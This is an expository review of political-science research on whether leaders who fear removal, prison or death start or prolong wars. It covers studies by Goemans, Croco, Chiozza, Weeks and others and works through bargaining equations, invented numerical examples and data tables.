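These estimates are less useful for understanding a leader who is already losing a war, because Goemans's model does not distinguish modest defeats from total ones. Researchers can judge whether that leader has anything left to lose only if they know whether rulers who lost badly fared worse than those who lost a little.

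### Do democratic leaders pay for defeat?

The studies disagree most about democracies. Debs and Goemans found that defeat multiplies a non-democratic leader's hazard of losing office by about 2.3, while neither victory nor defeat has a statistically significant effect on a democratic leader's. The difference between the two groups is significant only at the 10% level, so it does not firmly establish that war affects them differently. If regime type made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large up to one time in ten. The result for democratic leaders may also be uncertain because few of them have lost wars.

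Goemans notes that he and Giacomo Chiozza had already reported in 2004 that victory doesn't significantly lengthen a leader's time in office. This is awkward for any theory in which a ruler fights to save his job, because such a theory assumes that winning would help him keep it.

Other researchers think these averages mix leaders whom the public would treat very differently. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) separated leaders by whether they were responsible for the war. She calls a leader culpable if he was in power when the war began, or if he took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. An opposition politician who wins an election during a failing war and then ends it on poor terms is not culpable. Croco found that domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose but tend to spare those who are not culpable.

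Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War Outcomes and Leader Tenure*, added a second distinction, between leaders whose domestic institutions make them vulnerable to removal and leaders who are hard to remove. Non-democracies vary a great deal in how vulnerable their leaders are. In the study, war outcomes affected how long culpable democrats stayed in office, and they had a similar effect on culpable autocrats who were vulnerable to removal. They had no such effect on less vulnerable autocrats, culpable or not.

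Two cases fit this pattern. General Leopoldo Galtieri governed Argentina as part of a military junta, and his fellow officers removed him within days of the surrender in the Falklands in June 1982. Saddam Hussein's army suffered a far heavier defeat in Kuwait in 1991, but no institution in Iraq could remove him, and he stayed in power for twelve more years.

Both findings can be true. If voters punish the leaders who started a lost war but forgive the successors who inherited it, a study that pools both groups will find a weak average effect of defeat in democracies, where power often changes hands during a long war. Goemans's model includes a variable for leaders who inherited a conflict, but it assumes that defeat affects them the same way it affects other leaders. The average for non-democracies likewise combines leaders such as Galtieri with leaders such as Saddam, so it depends on how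 many of each are in the sample.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Croco and Weeks examine time in office, while Goemans counts regular and forcible removals separately. A culpable prime minister who loses a war and then an election has left office sooner than he otherwise would have, but he wasn't forcibly removed. Goemans finds that defeat has no statistically significant effect on regular removal, but his 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of almost 80% in the hazard of regular removal to a rise of almost 60%, so his estimate is compatible with a moderate electoral penalty.

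Goemans's method may also help explain why he found that defeat had no effect on regular removal. It assumes that a leader's risk of a coup is independent of his risk of regular removal, and statistical tests supported that assumption. But Goemans also argues that plotters hurry to act after a defeat, before the leader can be removed regularly. If he is right, some of the leaders who fell to coups would soon have lost office regularly, and the data would understate how much defeat weakens a leader in ordinary politics.

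Selection also complicates all these comparisons. Leaders choose their wars, and those with the most to fear from defeat should choose most carefully. If this were the only selection effect, leaders would rarely lose a war and then fall to a coup. Goemans found a strong link between defeat and coups, which he takes as evidence against simple selection. He acknowledges that leaders who are already in danger may be more willing to go to war. In that case, part of the apparent effect of defeat could come from weaknesses that existed before the war.

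The dispute matters most for Downs and Rocke's version of gambling for resurrection, in which the fear of losing office is enough to keep a leader fighting. If voters do punish culpable democratic leaders for defeat, a president or prime minister could have that motive. The dispute matters much less for the version based on exile, prison and death, because few democratic leaders face those penalties however a war ends.

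### Former leaders in their own courts

Most of this evidence is now old. The latest version of Archigos listed on its web page, *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875 - 2004*, ends in December 2015. *Codebook: Leader Survival Data* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset that goes back to 1789. The dataset includes how each leader left office but has no separate variable for what happened afterwards. *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Yukawa and Kubota) follows exiled leaders over the long term, beyond Archigos's one-year limit, but only those who lost power in political upheavals.

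Three recent cases show why that limit matters:

- Yoon Suk Yeol, the president of South Korea, declared martial law in December 2024, and parliament voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and he was back in detention that July. A Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026.
- Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled to India in August 2024 during a mass uprising. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence for crimes against humanity during the crackdown on protesters.
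- Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in 2022, and his term ended on schedule. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup to stay in power.

Under Archigos's rules, Yoon would count as removed by regular means and then imprisoned, because the court acted within the constitution and he was detained within a year. Hasina would count as exiled, since her death sentence came fifteen months after she lost office. Bolsonaro would probably count among the leaders who retired safely, because his house arrest began more than two and a half years after he left office.

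Three prominent trials can't establish that such prosecutions are becoming more common. They aren't new in South Korea, where a Seoul court in 1996 convicted former presidents Chun Doo-hwan, who had left office in 1988, and Roh Tae-woo, who had left in 1993.

The older data do suggest a rise over a longer period. Goemans and colleagues list 1,893 regular exits with known fates between 1875 and 2004, and 35 of those leaders went to prison within a year. Goemans's figures for 1919 to 2003 cover 1,298 of the exits and 32 of the imprisonments. That leaves about 600 regular exits, nearly all before 1919, and only three imprisonments, so the rate rose from about 0.5% to about 2.5%. The numbers are small, and the two tables may come from slightly different versions of the data. To find out whether the rise has continued since 2015, researchers would need to follow leaders for much longer than a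 year and count those who were never prosecuted as well as those who went on trial.

Whether more prosecutions would encourage gambling depends on what the courts punish. If former leaders go to prison for corruption or for decisions they made in ordinary government, leaving office on time becomes less attractive, which lowers S in the threshold rule. But the courts convicted Yoon and Bolsonaro for trying to seize or keep power unlawfully. A future president who thinks about copying them now has a clearer idea of the punishment he could face if he fails, and he can avoid it by leaving office as the law requires. These convictions mainly lower D, the value of a failed gamble, and so should discourage gambling. The effect is weaker if the president believes his opponents would find some other charge to bring against him even if he left on time.

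Successors may also have their own reasons for leniency. Goemans and colleagues found that, in 56 transitions to democracy since 1974, 16 of the previous authoritarian rulers suffered some punishment within a year. The new democracies that followed these 16 were slightly more likely to fail, though perhaps the new governments punished their predecessors where politics was already more violent. Even so, a new government that worries about its own survival has some reason not to punish the old ruler. The one-year data can't show whether such leniency usually lasts.

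## Do leaders who fear a coup or revolt start more conflicts?

Political scientists spent decades looking for diversionary wars without finding a consistent pattern. They had three explanations for why a leader in trouble might start one. The public may blame a foreign enemy for the leader's failures. A foreign threat may unite people behind whoever is in charge. Or the leader may be gambling for resurrection.

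By 2003, scholars had named almost every kind of regime as especially prone to diversionary war, including democracies, autocracies, oligarchies and countries changing from one system to another. That year, Chiozza and Goemans concluded in *Peace through Insecurity* that none of these claims had general support from quantitative research. They suspected this was partly because researchers had studied countries rather than leaders. For example, the United States had two presidents in 1953 and started a crisis with Guatemala that year. The newly elected Eisenhower made that decision, not the outgoing Truman, but a dataset with one entry per country per year doesn't show which of them was responsible.

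### Insecure leaders start fewer crises

Chiozza and Goemans collected data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. For each leader in each year, they recorded whether he lost office and whether he started an international crisis by threatening or using force.

The risk of losing office may affect whether a leader starts a crisis, but a crisis may also affect whether he loses office. If a leader loses office because a crisis he started went badly, a simple comparison could make it look as though he started it because he was about to lose office. To separate the two effects, the researchers first estimated each leader's risk of losing office, and his readiness to start a crisis, from background facts such as the type of regime, economic growth and his age. They then used the estimated risk, instead of whether he actually lost office, to explain crises, and used the estimated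 readiness to start a crisis to explain losses of office.

Their estimates of a leader's chance of starting a crisis in a given year are below. "Mixed" here means any regime in the middle of a standard democracy scale, which is broader than Goemans's usual definition.

| Regime | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
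| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| In turmoil or transition | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

In every kind of regime, secure leaders were about three times as likely to start a crisis as insecure ones, the opposite of what theories of diversionary war predict. Democratic leaders started about half as many crises as autocrats overall, but the difference disappeared after accounting for their risk of losing office. Chiozza and Goemans concluded that democratic leaders are more peaceful mainly because they are easier to remove.

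They also found no sign that the public rallies behind leaders in a crisis. The conditions that made a crisis more likely also made the leader more likely to lose office. Victory, however, cut a democratic leader's chance of losing office in a given year from about 17% to 9%, and an autocrat's from 7% to 3%, while defeat made no significant difference. These payoffs should tempt leaders to gamble, yet those most at risk of losing office held back.

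The size of the effect is doubtful. To separate the two directions of cause, researchers need something that changes a leader's risk of losing office but doesn't otherwise affect whether he starts a crisis. Chiozza and Goemans used the leader's age, how long leaders in his country usually last, and the outcome of any recent conflict. Conflict outcomes are a problem because many crises ended in the year they began, so a leader credited with a victory or a draw had often just started a crisis. Victories and draws also lowered his estimated risk, so some of the link between safety and aggression was built into the measure. When Chiozza and Goemans let conflict outcomes affect crises directly, the estimated effect fell by half, though it remained statistically significant. The remaining effect depends on age and usual time in office, which may not be perfect either. An elderly ruler might avoid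 a fight, or want one last triumph, for reasons unrelated to his hold on power.

The study may also explain why research that uses a weak economy as a sign of political trouble has had such mixed results. Faster growth made leaders more secure, and therefore more willing to start a crisis, but it also reduced crises directly. Because the two effects roughly cancelled out, a researcher who compared booms with recessions could find no difference in how often leaders started crises, even if insecurity strongly affected their decisions.

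### Fear of an election and fear of a coup

The 2003 analysis treated an election defeat and a coup as the same event. *Leaders and International Conflict* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2011) separated them and found that leaders were more likely to start a conflict if they expected to be removed by force, such as in a coup, and less likely if they expected a regular removal, such as an election defeat.

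A ruler who expects a coup has little left to lose and much more to gain from a war than a prime minister who is about to lose an election. The prime minister can usually retire safely, so he has little to gain from one.

An invented example shows how both of their results can be true. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 secure leaders start a crisis in a year. Of another 1,000 leaders who are insecure, 900 expect to lose an election, and 1% of them start a crisis, while 100 fear a coup, and 4% of them do. That makes 13 crises among the insecure leaders and 20 among the secure ones. A researcher who pools the insecure leaders will conclude that insecurity makes leaders less likely to start a crisis, although those who fear a coup are twice as likely to start one as secure leaders are.

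The book's third chapter examines how conflict affects each kind of removal, using a competing-risks model that estimates a separate hazard for each, as Goemans did in 2008. A leader who loses an election is treated as no longer observed in the analysis of coups from that day. Each country also has its own multiplier, in case its leaders fall more often than their measured circumstances would suggest. Data on growth and development were often missing, and governments may be least likely to record them when they are collapsing. Chiozza and Goemans therefore filled the gaps with five sets of statistical estimates and averaged the results. In the fourth chapter, they modelled conflict and removal jointly because each can cause the other.

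Like Goemans's analysis, the model assumes that the two dangers are independent. Their tests gave no reason to doubt this for all leaders taken together, but gave more reason to doubt it for particular groups. They wrote that one of the two tests rejected independence in only "a handful" of cases, but their table shows 25 rejections in 64 tests, including every test for democracies and for rich countries. That test splits the data at random, so it can give a different answer each time, and it probably works badly where forcible removals are very rare. Still, the results for leaders in general look more reliable than comparisons between types of country.

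A harder problem is that nobody observed what these leaders expected. The estimated risk is roughly what a well-informed outsider would have assigned, but the leader might have known of a plot that no dataset records, or been unaware of one that others knew about. Random errors of this kind would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one. But a hostile neighbour can easily cause both coups and wars, and a shared cause like that could create a false effect.

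### When war weakens a leader's rivals

Chiozza and Goemans also studied Central America from the 1840s to 1918, where presidents often lost power by force. Their exiled opponents could gather men and weapons in a neighbouring country, sometimes with its government's help. A president could protect himself by attacking that country or trying to install a friendlier president there. In 1907, for example, the Nicaraguan president José Santos Zelaya sent troops into Honduras alongside Honduran exiles, and they drove out its president, Manuel Bonilla.

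These presidents had good reason to connect war with their own survival, but many of their wars don't look like gambles for resurrection. If a neighbour is arming a president's enemies, attacking it may be the most direct way to stop them and a good bet. The cases also illustrate the problem of a common cause, because the neighbour's hostility raised the risks of both revolt and war. They show how fear of removal could lead to war, but not how often it does, since Central America was an unusually dangerous place to be president.

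In the book's second mechanism, war helps a leader by weakening his rivals at home. He can send unreliable regiments to the front, where they are far from the capital and may suffer heavy losses. He can also use the emergency to arrest opponents or buy off officers with plunder. Unlike a leader who is gambling on victory, he may benefit even from a stalemate, provided the troops he distrusts do the fighting.

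The two can be hard to tell apart, as in Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania. By the autumn of 1978, parts of the Ugandan army had turned against him. That October, Ugandan troops crossed the border and looted the Kagera region of north-western Tanzania, which Amin declared annexed. He may have wanted to get mutinous soldiers out of the way and give the others something to steal, which the invasion could have achieved without any lasting conquest. Or he may have hoped that new territory would restore his authority, in which case he was gambling on victory. Historians also disagree about how far he planned the attack, and some accounts say it grew out of the pursuit of mutineers across the border. Tanzania counter-attacked with the help of Ugandan exiles and captured Kampala in April 1979. Amin fled and spent most of the rest of his life in Saudi Arabia.

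The best evidence would be which units the ruler sent. A ruler who is gambling on victory should send his best troops, while one who wants to weaken his rivals should send his rivals' troops. The motive also matters for preventing such wars, because making victory look less likely should deter a gambler but may not deter a ruler who mainly wants his army somewhere else.

### How a dangerous retirement narrows the room for a deal

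War harms both sides, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Debs and Goemans's bargaining model explains why fewer settlements are acceptable when a leader would be in danger after losing office. Its central idea can be written as a simplified equation.

Suppose that two countries are dividing something worth 1. Let p be the share that a leader's country would get on average by fighting, and c the cost of the war to him. Let b be how much his chance of keeping office rises as his country's share goes from nothing to everything. Let G be how much better office is for him than whatever follows it, in the same units as the prize. He will then accept a peaceful share x if

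x ≥ p − c/(1 + bG).

The fraction is the most he will concede to avoid a war. When he concedes, he gives up part of the prize and also lowers his chance of staying in office, which matters more when being in office is much better for him than being out of it.

For example, let p be 0.5 and c be 0.1. A leader whose hold on office doesn't depend on the outcome has a b of 0, so he will accept as little as 0.4. If b is 0.5, a leader who expects a comfortable retirement (G = 1) will demand at least about 0.43, and one who expects to be shot (G = 6) will demand at least 0.475.

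In this simplified version some settlement still exists, because each leader will concede something. But two leaders who both expect execution can reach a deal only if their estimates of p differ by no more than 0.05, compared with 0.2 for two leaders whose office doesn't depend on the outcome. Fear of punishment can therefore turn an ordinary disagreement about who is stronger into one that the two sides can't settle, even if neither leader wants a war.

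This is also different from gambling, because the leader in the equation demands more in negotiations but doesn't prefer risk. If he could have the average result of the war for certain without fighting, he would take it.

Debs and Goemans tested their argument among dictatorships, where leaders' fates vary much more than in democracies. Civilian dictators fare better after losing office than other dictators, and they fight fewer wars, as the model implies. But civilian dictators differ from generals and kings in other ways. Career officers may have more faith in force. Many civilian dictators also depend on a ruling party that can restrain them, and some scholars think this restraint is why they fight fewer wars.

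### Rulers whom nobody can punish

Jessica Weeks, a political scientist who studies how dictatorships make foreign policy, is the best-known advocate of the view that leaders with less to fear start more conflicts. She argues that dictators are more likely to start them when no group around them can hold them to account. In her research, civilian dictatorships whose elites could restrain the leader were about as peaceful as democracies, while regimes dominated by one man were more aggressive.

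*Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) applies the argument to China. In January 2026 the Chinese defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general. He was the fifth to fall since 2022 of the six generals on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Officers who lose their posts also lose the troops, money and contacts they would need to organise against Xi Jinping, and their former colleagues avoid them for fear of sharing their fate. If nobody strikes back, those who remain become more convinced that resistance is hopeless. Xi would then have less reason to worry about what would happen to him if a war went badly.

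Sudduth gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who removed his potential rivals before he invaded Kuwait in 1990, barely consulted his senior officers, and stayed in power after a crushing defeat. She adds that the struggle for absolute power may favour men who already believe in violence. If so, the absence of punishment would explain only part of their aggression, because they might have been aggressive under any system.

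But purges also weaken the army. They remove experienced commanders, break up the relationships that joint operations depend on, and teach the remaining officers to report what the leader wants to hear. Zhang was one of the few Chinese commanders with substantial combat experience, and a ruler planning a major war has good reason to keep such people. Sudduth notes that Chinese leaders were more likely to promote officers with combat experience when they felt threatened from abroad, as they did after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. She doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger in Xi's case.

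Her evidence also gives reason not to treat purges as a sign that a leader fears a coup. Research she cites indicates that leaders tend to purge their top officers when the army is too disorganised to overthrow them. A researcher who used purges to identify the leaders most afraid of a coup might therefore pick out those who were least at risk of one.

The bargaining equation can express both arguments. Fear increases bG, which reduces what a leader will concede. A ruler whom nobody can punish has a b close to 0, which by itself would make him more willing to compromise. But he may also feel little of the war's cost, since the people who die in it are others who cannot vote him out. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.01, he will accept nothing less than 0.49, which makes him more stubborn than the leader who expects to be shot. If he wants the war for its own sake, c is negative, and he will demand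 more than he expects to win by fighting.

### Gambling democrats and comfortable autocrats

*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) puts both kinds of risk-taking into one model. Every leader in the model needs a certain number of backers to stay in office, and rewards them with public goods, which everyone enjoys, and private favours, which only the backers receive. An autocrat needs few backers, so he can give each of them large favours. At first the backers can't be sure he will keep them. Over time he learns whom he likes and replaces the rest. Those who remain become confident that the favours will continue, so they grow more loyal and he becomes more secure. A democratic leader has too many backers to reward this way, so time in office adds little to his security.

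A foreign dispute makes the leader's performance more variable. Let m be his margin of safety, the amount by which his backers expect to be better off with him than with a replacement. If the dispute doesn't change what they can expect on average, his chance of survival is

Φ(m/σ) without the dispute and Φ(m/√(σ² + γ²)) with it,

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in Goemans and Fey's model, σ measures the ordinary ups and downs of politics, and γ measures the extra uncertainty from the dispute. With σ and γ both set at 1, the formulas give these figures:

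| Leader's margin of safety | Survives without a dispute | Survives with a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (likely to fall) | 16% | 24% |
| 1 (fairly safe) | 84% | 76% |
| 3 (very safe) | 99.9% | 98.3% |

The first leader improves his chances by starting a dispute, which is gambling for resurrection. The second has the most to lose. The third loses so little that he can start a dispute for any private reason. Risk-taking is therefore most attractive to the least and most secure leaders. A study that fits a single upward or downward trend to all leaders could miss this, and if most leaders are fairly safe, it would mainly compare the second and third rows. That may be one reason Chiozza and Goemans found in 2003 that secure leaders start more crises.

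Valenzuela Correa and Smith expect democratic leaders to gamble when they are close to losing office, perhaps because an election is near. This seems to contradict the 2011 finding that leaders who expect a regular removal are more cautious. The models differ in what they assume about life after office. In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model, losing office is equally bad however it happens, so a president facing defeat at the polls is as desperate as a dictator facing a coup. If the president would retire comfortably and cares about the country, he has less reason to gamble. The model also implies that an autocrat with a negative margin should gamble.

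They tested the model with monthly data on leaders of 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New leaders of democracies and non-democracies started disputes at similar rates. But their main estimates imply that after ten years in office, a non-democratic leader's odds of starting a dispute in a given month are about 43% higher than when he took power, while a democratic leader's are about 26% lower. For disputes that turned violent, the odds are about 68% higher for the non-democratic leader and about 43% lower for the democratic one.

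This supports the part of the theory about comfortable autocrats, but dictators who last ten years may also have been more ruthless from the start, and comparing leaders within the same country doesn't fully remove that difference. The prediction about gambling remains untested, because Valenzuela Correa and Smith had no good monthly measure of how likely each leader thought he was to lose power. They found that an approaching election had no reliable effect on how likely democracies were to start disputes. But an approaching election should tempt only the leaders who expect to lose it and should make the others more careful, so an average across all of them is weak evidence about gambling.

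### Telling fear from impunity

Comparing types of regime won't settle whether fear or impunity leads rulers to start conflicts, because the same dictator can be in danger one year and secure a few years later. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 fits the impunity account well, but he also had enormous debts from the war with Iran and a huge army to pay, and he may have felt less secure than he looked. Following individual rulers over time would be more informative. Rulers should start more conflicts soon after a failed coup or the discovery of a serious plot if fear drives them, and after they have broken the opposition and have nobody left to fear if impunity does.

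An even better test would be a change in what a ruler faces after leaving office that didn't also change how secure he is in office. Suppose a foreign government credibly offers a dictator asylum. If he was taking risks because he feared prison or death, he should become more cautious. If he was taking them because he expected to survive any failure, the offer should make little difference, or might even make him slightly bolder.

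A ruler who badly needs a victory should also put more effort into preparing to win than one who can live with a defeat. Saddam improved his army, by promoting officers on merit and letting his commanders train and communicate properly, only once he realised that losing to Iran could cost him power. Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model similarly implies, though they haven't tested this, that established autocrats put less effort into their disputes than new ones, because they would rather spend the money on their supporters.

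The difference may be clearest when a war is going badly. A ruler whom nobody can punish can accept defeat, as Saddam did over Kuwait in 1991, but one who expects a coup if he loses has a reason to keep fighting.

All of these tests need evidence of the threat to the leader that dates from before the fighting. Dictators invent plots to justify arrests and hide real ones to avoid looking weak, so their public statements are a poor guide. The most useful sources are probably their security services' files, which usually become available only after the regime falls.

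## Are moderately repressive regimes the most likely to fight on in a losing war?

Rulers who expect a coup or a revolt after any defeat should be the hardest to persuade to make peace. Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, argued that these are the rulers of mixed regimes, who keep fighting losing wars in the hope of turning them around, while democracies and harsh dictatorships try to get out.

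If he is right, moderately repressive regimes should fight longer losing wars than regimes that are either less or more repressive. A study that compares democracies with all other governments could easily miss this pattern, because it would group the most stubborn rulers with the least stubborn ones.

### Why a war can go on after both sides know who is winning

In Goemans's account, a war ends only when neither side demands more than the other is willing to give up. A winner who sees the loser weakening can ask for more, so a war does not always end when the loser gives in, though many earlier writers thought it did. In February 1918, for example, Leon Trotsky and some other Bolshevik leaders thought Russia could end its war with Germany by refusing to fight, but the German army resumed its advance and met little opposition. When the Bolsheviks accepted Germany's terms, Germany issued harsher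 ones, and the Bolsheviks accepted those too.

The two sides may therefore agree about who is winning without getting any closer to peace. Suppose that two countries are fighting over some territory, and that each has a minimum share it will accept. A deal is possible only if the two minimums add up to 100% or less. These invented figures show what might happen once it becomes clear which country is stronger:

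| Situation | Winning side's minimum | Losing side's minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fighting | 60% | 55% | 115% |
| The loser lowers its demands a lot | 75% | 20% | 95% |
| The loser lowers its demands a little | 75% | 40% | 115% |
| The loser doesn't lower its demands | 75% | 55% | 130% |

Goemans thinks that most governments lower their demands when they learn that they will probably lose, but that mixed regimes refuse to and sometimes raise them. A ruler may raise his demands because he has to justify the war to people who have suffered for it. As their suffering grows, a small gain that would have satisfied them in the first year may no longer be enough to save him.

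### Three rulers facing the same defeat

Goemans argues that a moderate defeat has different consequences for each kind of ruler. A democratic leader may lose the next election, but he can retire safely. A harsh dictator can use his police and army to stay in power unless the defeat destroys them. The ruler of a mixed regime has many enemies because he has shut much of the population out of politics, but he doesn't repress them enough to be safe from them. He is likely to lose both his office and his freedom or life even after a moderate defeat.

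Suppose that keeping office is worth 1 to a ruler, a safe exit is worth 0, and exile, prison or death is worth −2. Suppose also that a disastrous defeat would bring punishment to all three, and that victory would keep all three in office. The threshold rule then gives the chance of victory that each needs before fighting on is worthwhile for him:

| Ruler | After a moderate defeat | After a disastrous defeat | Chance of victory he needs |
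|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Safe exit (0) | Punishment (−2) | Two thirds |
| Harsh dictator | Stays in office (1) | Punishment (−2) | Certainty |
| Ruler of a mixed regime | Punishment (−2) | Punishment (−2) | Any chance at all |

If the democrat fights on, he can gain 1 or lose 2, so victory has to be twice as likely as disaster for fighting to be worthwhile. The dictator can keep his office by settling, so victory offers him nothing more. The ruler of the mixed regime can't make his position worse, so even a 1% chance of victory is better for him than peace.

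The democrat's result is the most fragile of the three because it assumes that a disastrous defeat would bring him punishment, and democratic leaders rarely suffer exile, prison or death. If the chance of punishment after such a defeat were only one in ten, he would need just a 17% chance of victory to fight on. If it were zero, any chance of victory would be enough for him too, and he would behave like the leader in Downs and Rocke's model.

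Democratic leaders might still settle early if voters reward them for it, and Goemans expects democracies to withdraw from failing wars to satisfy the public. For example, if a quick peace gave the leader a 30% chance of staying in office, and a disaster carried a 10% chance of punishment, he would need a 42% chance of victory for fighting on to be worthwhile. So the argument that democracies get out quickly depends a good deal on how voters treat a leader who admits failure.

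"Any chance at all" is also too strong for most mixed regimes. In Goemans's 2008 estimates, a ruler who had seized power and then lost a war he started had a 37% chance of being overthrown within a year in a mixed regime and 24% in an autocracy. Suppose that such rulers keep their jobs if they aren't overthrown, and that a disaster would certainly ruin them. To justify fighting on, the ruler of the mixed regime then needs a 63% chance of victory and the autocrat needs 76%. The difference is in the direction Goemans predicted but much smaller than the example suggests.

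Those estimates treat all defeats alike and apply the same multiplier to every regime, but the 2000 theory depends on differences between defeats and between regimes. The estimates may greatly understate the danger to a ruler whose country has already suffered years of heavy losses.

### The evidence on length and deaths

Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, tested the argument by comparing what happened to leaders of the three kinds of regime after they lost wars. Some stayed in power, some only lost power, and others also suffered exile, imprisonment or death. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to suffer exile, imprisonment or death after both moderate and disastrous defeats. Wars that mixed regimes lost also lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

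These results support both the motive and the behaviour, which makes them stronger evidence than support for only one would be. But wars between countries are rare, and sorting leaders by three kinds of regime and two kinds of defeat splits them into six groups. Even the data Croco later collected contain only 107 leaders who were in charge of a losing side when the war ended. An even split would put about 18 in each group, so a few doubtful classifications could noticeably change the results.

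Another problem is telling cause from effect. Suppose a ruler fights for four years, loses moderately and goes to prison. Goemans would say he fought for so long because he expected prison. But his people may have imprisoned him because he fought for so long, in which case he might have been safe if he had settled after the first year. The fates of leaders who fought on can't show what would have happened to them if they had stopped.

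Researchers also struggle to know which side was losing at any given time. One of Goemans's objections to the view that wars end when the loser gives in is that researchers can't easily identify the loser independently of the outcome. His comparison of losing regimes has a similar difficulty. A country that was winning until the last few months counts as a loser, even though its ruler had no reason to gamble for most of the war. A ruler who gambled and won doesn't count as a loser.

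The finding about deaths adds less than it might seem to, since longer wars usually kill more people. Deaths are also concentrated in very few wars. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, sorted the interstate wars of the past two centuries by how long they lasted and how fast they killed people, counting a war as long if it lasted more than a year:

| Type of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Examples |
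|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | 43% | 2% | Falklands War, Kosovo War |
| Short, high intensity | 29% | 3% | Russo-Finnish War, Persian Gulf War |
| Long, low intensity | 18% | 9% | Vietnam War, Franco-Turkish War |
| Long, high intensity | 10% | 86% | The world wars, Iran-Iraq War |

A tenth of wars account for 86% of the deaths, so one or two wars can determine which kind of regime appears to fight the bloodiest ones. The First World War is an obvious candidate. Goemans also used it for his detailed case studies of Germany, Russia, France and Britain, so his historical and statistical evidence probably overlap.

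A ruler may also prolong a war without gambling on victory. If he will go to prison when the war ends, he has a reason to keep fighting even with no hope of winning, because he stays in power for as long as it lasts. A ruler who only wants to delay the war's end should avoid high-variance strategies, which could bring defeat sooner, while one who is gambling should choose them. Either motive can produce a long war, so a ruler's choice of strategy is better evidence of gambling than the war's length.

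### Does it matter more who started the war?

A country's type of regime seldom changes during a war, so it can't easily explain why a government that has fought for three years settles in the fourth, but a change of leader might. Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, argues that researchers should examine individual leaders instead of grouping them by regime. She thinks the most important difference between leaders is whether they are culpable for the war, since culpable leaders have more to fear from losing and so more reason to fight on.

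Croco tested this by examining whether countries won, settled for a loss or a draw, or kept fighting in each month of a war. She accounted for military strength, the enemy's aims, how long the war had lasted, and whether the country was a democracy and had joined the war voluntarily. A culpable leader's odds of fighting for another month rather than settling for a loss or a draw were about 1.9 times those of a leader who was not culpable, though this result was significant only at the 10% level.

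Her comparison of leaders who took over during a war is more informative, because none of them had started it. Among them, the odds of fighting on were 6.6 times as high for leaders who were politically connected to a culpable predecessor. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 15, but even the low end is a large effect.

Countries that are tired of a war might choose an outsider because he promises to end it. If so, his lack of responsibility for the war wouldn't be the reason he made peace. Croco found no sign that poor recent results on the battlefield made an unconnected successor more likely, which makes this explanation somewhat less plausible. But a country can want peace for reasons that battlefield results don't capture, such as hunger or unpaid soldiers.

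Her results for democracies fit poorly with Goemans's theory. Democracies settled no faster than other countries, and she estimated that they were somewhat slower, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't refute his theory, because she compared democracies with all other countries combined. If harsh dictatorships settle quickly and mixed regimes slowly, their average might be close to that of democracies.

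Responsibility can't fully replace regime type as an explanation. Of the 107 leaders in Croco's data who were in charge of a losing side when the war ended, 92 were culpable, so something else must explain why some of them settled early and others didn't. Regime type could be part of the answer, since a culpable prime minister usually risks losing an election, while a culpable ruler of a mixed regime may risk his life. In *War outcomes and leader tenure*, Croco and Weeks likewise found that responsibility matters most when a country's institutions make it possible to remove the leader.

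Croco also found that culpable leaders are more likely to achieve favourable outcomes, which is surprising if they are making bad bets. They may put more effort into winning, or they may have started only wars they had a good chance of winning, while other leaders inherited failing wars. So some culpable leaders who fight on are probably right to do so, even from their country's point of view.

### Finding someone else to blame

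A culpable leader may be able to settle if he can blame someone else for the defeat. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the Decider's Dilemma*, suggested that the foreign minister is a good person to blame. As the country's chief diplomat, the minister can be held responsible for failing to get acceptable terms earlier, even if he took no part in negotiations.

They first compared how long leaders' wars lasted, using 271 cases of a country at war between 1849 and 2003. After two years, about 25% of culpable leaders' wars were still going on, compared with about 15% of other leaders' wars. They then looked at how long foreign ministers stayed in office and found that replacing the minister shortened wars that ended in defeat.

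A leader who has already decided to make peace might replace a minister who opposes it, or appoint someone the enemy will talk to. The replacement would then be a result of the decision to settle. Because the end of a war and the replacement of a minister can affect each other, Quiroz Flores and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the two together. They didn't test whether the leaders who replaced their ministers escaped punishment, which is the part of the argument that matters most for gambling.

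Even imperfect protection could make a ruler less willing to fight on. If dismissing the foreign minister gave the ruler of a mixed regime a 25% chance of keeping office after a moderate defeat, he would need a 25% chance of victory to justify continuing the war, whereas any chance would be enough without that protection. But the people he has shut out of politics may want him gone no matter who negotiated the peace. Quiroz Flores and colleagues expect the tactic to work best in democracies, where leaders often dismiss ministers for poor performance. Autocrats tend to keep weak ministers because a competent and popular one could become a rival.

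### Responsible leaders in civil wars

Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, applied the idea of responsibility to both rebel leaders and heads of government, using a random global sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. She counted leaders as culpable if their own supporters and their opponents saw them as responsible for the war. These leaders have to fear both groups, because a peace agreement may leave them at the mercy of their opponents.

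Wars were less likely to end while culpable leaders were in power. Those leaders were less likely to make concessions and more likely to end with a major victory or a total defeat. Prorok also checked whether they had reason to fear punishment, and found that culpable leaders were more likely to be punished when their side did badly.

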